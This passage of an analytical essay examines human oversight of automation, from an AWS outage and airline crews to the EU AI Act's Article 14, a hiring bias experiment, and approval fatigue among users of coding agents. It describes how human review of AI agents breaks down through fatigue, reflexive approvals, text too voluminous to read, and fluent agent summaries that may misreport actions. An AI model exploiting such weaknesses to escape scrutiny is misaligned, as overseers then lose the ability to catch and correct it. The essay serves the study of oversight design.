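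An invented example shows how this can go on indefinitely. Suppose 35,000 requests are waiting, the system handles 5,000 a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. A new request waits seven minutes, so it has expired by the time the system reaches it, and another has joined the queue in its place. The system keeps processing requests at full speed without answering any of them in time. If engineers clear the queue and then keep it below 25,000, every request gets an answer before it expires.

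AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies over nearly two hours, taking care not to make the problem worse. They then limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. The restarts cleared the queues, and about 75 minutes later every server was under management again.

A backlog of network settings caused the next delay. New virtual machines started before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed sound equipment. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered an automatic safeguard, which acted on the bad information and took working capacity out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by switching the safeguard off.

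AWS says its system "ultimately required manual operator intervention to correct", so this is a clearer case of human recovery than either A320 event. The engineers had time, and virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, so the engineers could limit new launches to help the other systems recover. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. But this is the company's own account, and it omits the remedies that failed and the number of people involved.

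### Counting successful interventions

Crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on about 20 per cent of normal flights, according to *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by a working group from the FAA and the aviation industry. The group used accident reports, pilots' voluntary reports and notes from observers who sat in cockpits during ordinary flights. It concluded that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes depend too much on automation and make mistakes when flying by hand.

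Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used the 20 per cent figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They were responding to a common claim that human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of accidents, which some people take as a reason to remove pilots. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's airliners made about 244 million jet flights and had 388 accidents. That gives:

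- 80 per cent of 388, or about 310 accidents involving human error;
- 20 per cent of 244 million, or about 48.8 million flights on which crews managed a malfunction.

Crews therefore managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error. The 310 accidents were well documented, but hardly anyone had studied the other 48.8 million flights.

Most of those malfunctions were probably minor, so this is not a count of accidents prevented. Let q be the share of these flights that would have ended in an accident if the crew had not acted. The number of accidents prevented is then roughly 48.8 million × q:

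| Value of q | Accidents prevented | Accidents involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 310 |

If q is well above 1 in 157,000, crews prevented many more accidents than their errors contributed to. If q is well below that, they prevented many fewer, at least for malfunctions. The 20 per cent figure gives no information about q, so it can't show whether people prevent more accidents than they cause.

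The 80 per cent figure can't settle the question either, because it describes accidents that happened, while the case for removing pilots depends on how many accidents per flight there would be without them. In some of the 310 accidents, the crew may have tried and failed to save an aircraft that would have crashed anyway. Crews also deal with storms, traffic and other people's mistakes, which a count of malfunctions leaves out. Aircraft without pilots would also have accidents of their own.

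Any count also depends on what qualifies as an intervention. All five cases described here qualify if it is enough that people managed a failure and the outcome was tolerable, but only Qantas 32 and the Amazon outage clearly qualify if people's actions must have restored safe operation.

Holbrook and colleagues looked for better evidence in interviews with pilots and air traffic controllers, in voluntary reports and in flight data. These sources can show how people adapt, but not what would have happened if they hadn't. To estimate q, researchers could replay a random sample of recorded malfunctions in a simulator without the crew's response. They would also need to record whether a procedure covered each fault, because the 20 per cent figure combines failures that crews handled with a routine checklist and failures they had to work out for themselves.

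## Human oversight of AI systems: rules, experiments and usage records

Pilots and control-room operators train for years to oversee machines that do a fairly fixed job. Many people who now oversee AI systems do it alongside other work. For example, a recruiter might review a computer's ranking of job applicants, or a programmer might approve commands before a coding program runs them. The European Union has made this kind of oversight a legal requirement for some uses, but researchers are still working out how well people do it.

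### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 covers human oversight and mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Either way, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

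- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must also separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

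The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU explained that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected.

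Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and never come under Article 14 if it does not significantly change the system's design.

### Does the law demand abilities people lack?

The policy researcher Ben Green has argued that rules like these rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and adds that companies can use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than it is. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better systems are harder to supervise, because people trust accurate systems more and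 so are less likely to notice their failures. As with older automation, that doesn't by itself make better systems more dangerous, because they also fail less often.

The best reply to the critics is that Article 14 puts the first duty on designers. If nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system, its provider has broken the rule, however diligent the reviewers are. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it requires only that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

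Systems also differ in how much influence a person has. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify systems by how many times a person's answer can change the result, apart from stopping the system. A driver whose route planner offers a single route can only take it or ignore it, so the number is zero. Choosing from a list of routes gives the driver one real decision. A planner that keeps asking questions, such as when the driver needs to arrive and who else is coming, allows many. Chiodo and colleagues think Article 14 only partly accounts for these differences, and they warn against scapegoating people who had little control. They generally favour more involvement because it gives people more chances to correct a problem, but acknowledge that it makes the outcome less predictable.

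### The hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination, one of the harms that Article 14 is meant to reduce. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 volunteers in Germany and Italy, who acted as applicants. The volunteers added up numbers for five minutes as a work test and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

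The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how applicants would perform. A "generic" model used six characteristics, including gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 91 to 85 per cent.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

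Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

Yet the participants did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

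These results are compatible. The 477 people with the generic AI made 5,724 choices in total, and a weak influence in the same direction across those choices can shift the overall pattern even if most people ignore most of the advice. A reviewer may feel independent of a system that still affects the outcome.

In this experiment, changing the AI had more effect than warning the people who used it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment supports this, at least for short choices between strangers. The experiment did not measure how many individual errors reviewers catch. It also cannot show whether explanations helped, because everyone who received advice saw how each characteristic had affected the grade.

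Thirteen of the professionals took part in later interviews and workshops. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out. Without that information, a reviewer can hardly learn which overrides were mistakes. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the results of decisions as well as the reviewers who make them.

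### Explanations, delays and combined performance

Explaining a recommendation can make it more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with mixed results. In a 2023 experiment, doctors who were not specialists in the task benefited from correct, explained advice when they reviewed X-rays. In a 2024 personnel-selection experiment, explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

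Making people wait before they can accept advice might give them time to check it. The 2002 life-support experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which included a fixed veto period, offers some indirect support, but it cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the degree of automation.

Wilson and colleagues also describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance in tasks that involved making decisions and improved it in tasks that involved creating something. The combination also did worse when the AI alone outperformed the people, and better when it did not. Wilson and colleagues suggest that improving AI could therefore lead to poorer outcomes.

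This doesn't follow, because the standard of comparison rises with the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 90 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. The combination is 5 points worse than the AI but 15 points better than the person. If the AI had been right only 75 per cent of the time and the combination 78 per cent, the review would have counted a gain, although the combined decisions would have been less accurate than in the first case. The review does show that adding a human reviewer to a good system can introduce more errors than it removes.

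### How AI agents differ from older automation

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. A coding agent might read and edit a company's files, install software and run tests, all in response to one sentence from a programmer.

Billings wanted automation to behave predictably so that pilots could recognise when it behaved abnormally. An autopilot holding a heading has a narrow range of normal behaviour, but an agent repairing a website has a wide one, because a sensible repair might involve nearly any file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that designers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Many of an agent's failures are therefore unforeseen in the sense used here.

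Agents also produce text faster than people can read it. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 words of code, commands and notes a minute, and its user reads 250. After 45 minutes the user is 33,750 words behind and needs another two and a quarter hours to catch up. The user may therefore not read about a harmful step until long after the agent has taken it.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave 12 people in four workshops a milder version of this problem. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

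A third difference is that an agent describes its own work in fluent prose. This can help, since Norman's main complaint was that automation was silent. But the description may be wrong, and good writing makes it convincing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. To check an agent's summary properly, a user has to compare it with the record of the agent's actions, and the volume of that record is again a problem.

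### How often users approve and interrupt

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to the company. By default, the agent originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

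The figures in this table come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and from summaries by Blockchain News and jc-aiwiki of Anthropic's February 2026 study. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Sessions in which new users approve everything automatically | About 20% |
| The same after 750 sessions | Over 40% |
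| Turns that new users interrupt | About 5% |
| Turns that experienced users interrupt | About 9% |
| Typical (median) turn | 45 seconds |
| Longest one turn in 1,000, October 2025 | Under 25 minutes |
| Longest one turn in 1,000, January 2026 | Over 45 minutes |

Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent. A high rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous and users approve 97 per cent of the total, the 30 requests they refuse could include all the dangerous ones or none. To find out, someone has to establish which requests were dangerous.

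The increase in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may have been changing a default they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have had good experiences with the agent, since others may have stopped using it.

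Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which automated checks make most permission decisions, the default on several of its plans. The company says auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. This is plausible if users were approving requests out of habit, because a check that catches even a few dangerous actions can then do better than a person. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and sells the product. It also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from others, and the number of changes does not measure how many errors they made.

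### Approving every step or watching and interrupting

Approving every step is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The system waits for the user's approval before it acts, so a moment's inattention should only delay the work. Once approval becomes a reflex, the steps still slow the user down but provide little protection.

Watching the agent and interrupting it when necessary avoids this tedium, and someone following the whole sequence may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task even though each step looks reasonable. But the watcher has to spot the problem unaided, which people do poorly over long periods, and early enough to stop it. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second. A typical turn lasts 45 seconds, so a user who looks away to answer a message may miss all of it.

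Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve more of its actions and also interrupt it more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they tend to step in when something seems unusual. This may reflect skill. But users who have switched approvals off can correct the agent only by interrupting it, whereas those who approve each step can also refuse one. The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent might therefore mean that people are correcting the agent in a different way without catching more errors.

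Users make better use of their attention when they review hard-to-undo actions beforehand and the rest afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and its user has ten minutes to review them, which allows three seconds for each. If only ten of the actions are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending money or publishing a page, the user can spend a full minute on each of those, let the rest go ahead, and review the rest together when the agent has finished.

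The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to list in advance the actions that need approval, and can miss one that looks harmless but isn't. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage, limits the harm without relying on anyone's judgement. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, since users have to configure each new capability.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

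Mitchell and colleagues published their paper in August 2026. They argue that supervising agents wears away the abilities it requires:

1. Testing cannot cover everything an agent might do, so people have to supervise it as it works.
2. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants to get a job done and has to approve a stream of requests along the way.
3. Under this load, people switch from careful reasoning to quick shortcuts.
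4. Because the agent does the work, people get less practice at it and become worse at judging it.
5. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. Tired people approve confident, easily skimmed output, so later agents may produce more of it.

The first four steps apply the ironies of automation to agents, and the fifth adds a feedback loop. The second and third steps fit what programmers report and the laboratory finding that people miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention. The fourth is less certain, since studies of skill loss in doctors have conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. They call the feedback loop "potential" and offer no measurements of it.

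Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. Another objection is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these would help, but point out that a display cannot remove the fatigue of a long shift, and that people with fading skills may not be able to use an explanation.

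A third objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. Some oversight will therefore remain necessary, but it does not follow that total harm will grow.

### Remedies for developers and employers

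Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of supervisors as seriously as the abilities of agents. Their suggestions for developers include:

- asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- letting users choose whether and when to see the AI's output;
- asking what evidence would change a user's mind before an important approval;
- grouping related changes so that users can review them together;
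- using software to check anything that doesn't need human judgement.

Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and remove productivity targets that reward quick approval. The person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval.

Employers could also measure how well people supervise AI systems. A reviewer who takes less and less time but approves as much as ever may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as its supervisor tires. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge staff.

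Planting known errors in the output is the most direct of these measurements. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 66 and 90 per cent. A company might need years to learn as much from natural errors. The test provides little information about how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and reviewers may be more careful if they know about it.

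Mitchell and colleagues drew many of these ideas from earlier research, but did not test them on people supervising agents. Some have close relatives among the experiments already described:

| Remedy | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people about errors | Berlin life-support experiment | 18 of 42 still followed a wrong diagnosis |
| Letting people experience an error early | Second Berlin experiment | Share who followed a later wrong diagnosis fell from 20% to 5% |
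| Removing gender and nationality from the AI's data | Hiring and lending experiment | Gender bias disappeared, but nationality bias remained |
| Explaining the advice | Personnel-selection experiment cited by Gaube and colleagues | No reduction in harm from wrong advice |
| Regular work without automation | Flight simulation with ten-minute manual periods | No lasting loss, but no test of whether the practice protected people |
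| Replacing manual approval with automated checks | Anthropic's own comparison | Equal or better on every measure tested |

Among ways to improve the reviewer, early experience of an error has the best support here, which is a reason to try planted errors first. However, the Berlin participants were students, and the effect may be smaller for someone who reviews an agent's work all day. Faas and colleagues propose 12 design considerations to keep reviewers motivated as well as accurate, but these also need testing.

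### When effective oversight may not be possible

Mitchell and colleagues mostly ask how to support supervisors. Gaube and colleagues, who include researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, also ask what should happen if no amount of support is enough. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so simply putting a person in the role isn't enough to count as success.

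In their framework, a person must have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly. The person then needs the ability and authority to act, and an action that will work. A weakness in any one of these five conditions can cause the person to fail, even if the other four are met. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones do, the person succeeds in only 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, of cases.

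Gaube and colleagues therefore spread oversight over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI report, a developer might look for a decline in performance across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might require the developer to retrain the system. The later layers can catch patterns that nobody could see in a single case, but too late to help the first patients affected.

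Adding a second overseer does not always improve protection. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four examples and found, in the one on hiring, a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which should help, but only if the second person doesn't simply trust the first. The four examples tested whether the framework was useful for planning, not whether it reduced errors.

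Gaube and colleagues say real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact. Such systems might also need limits that designers build in before anyone uses them. Gaube and colleagues leave open what regulators should do when meaningful oversight cannot be achieved. Bainbridge's answer for dangerous plants that nobody could make safe was not to build them. Article 14, read literally, leads to a similar result for high-risk AI, because a provider cannot meet a duty to make a system "effectively overseen" if nobody can oversee it.
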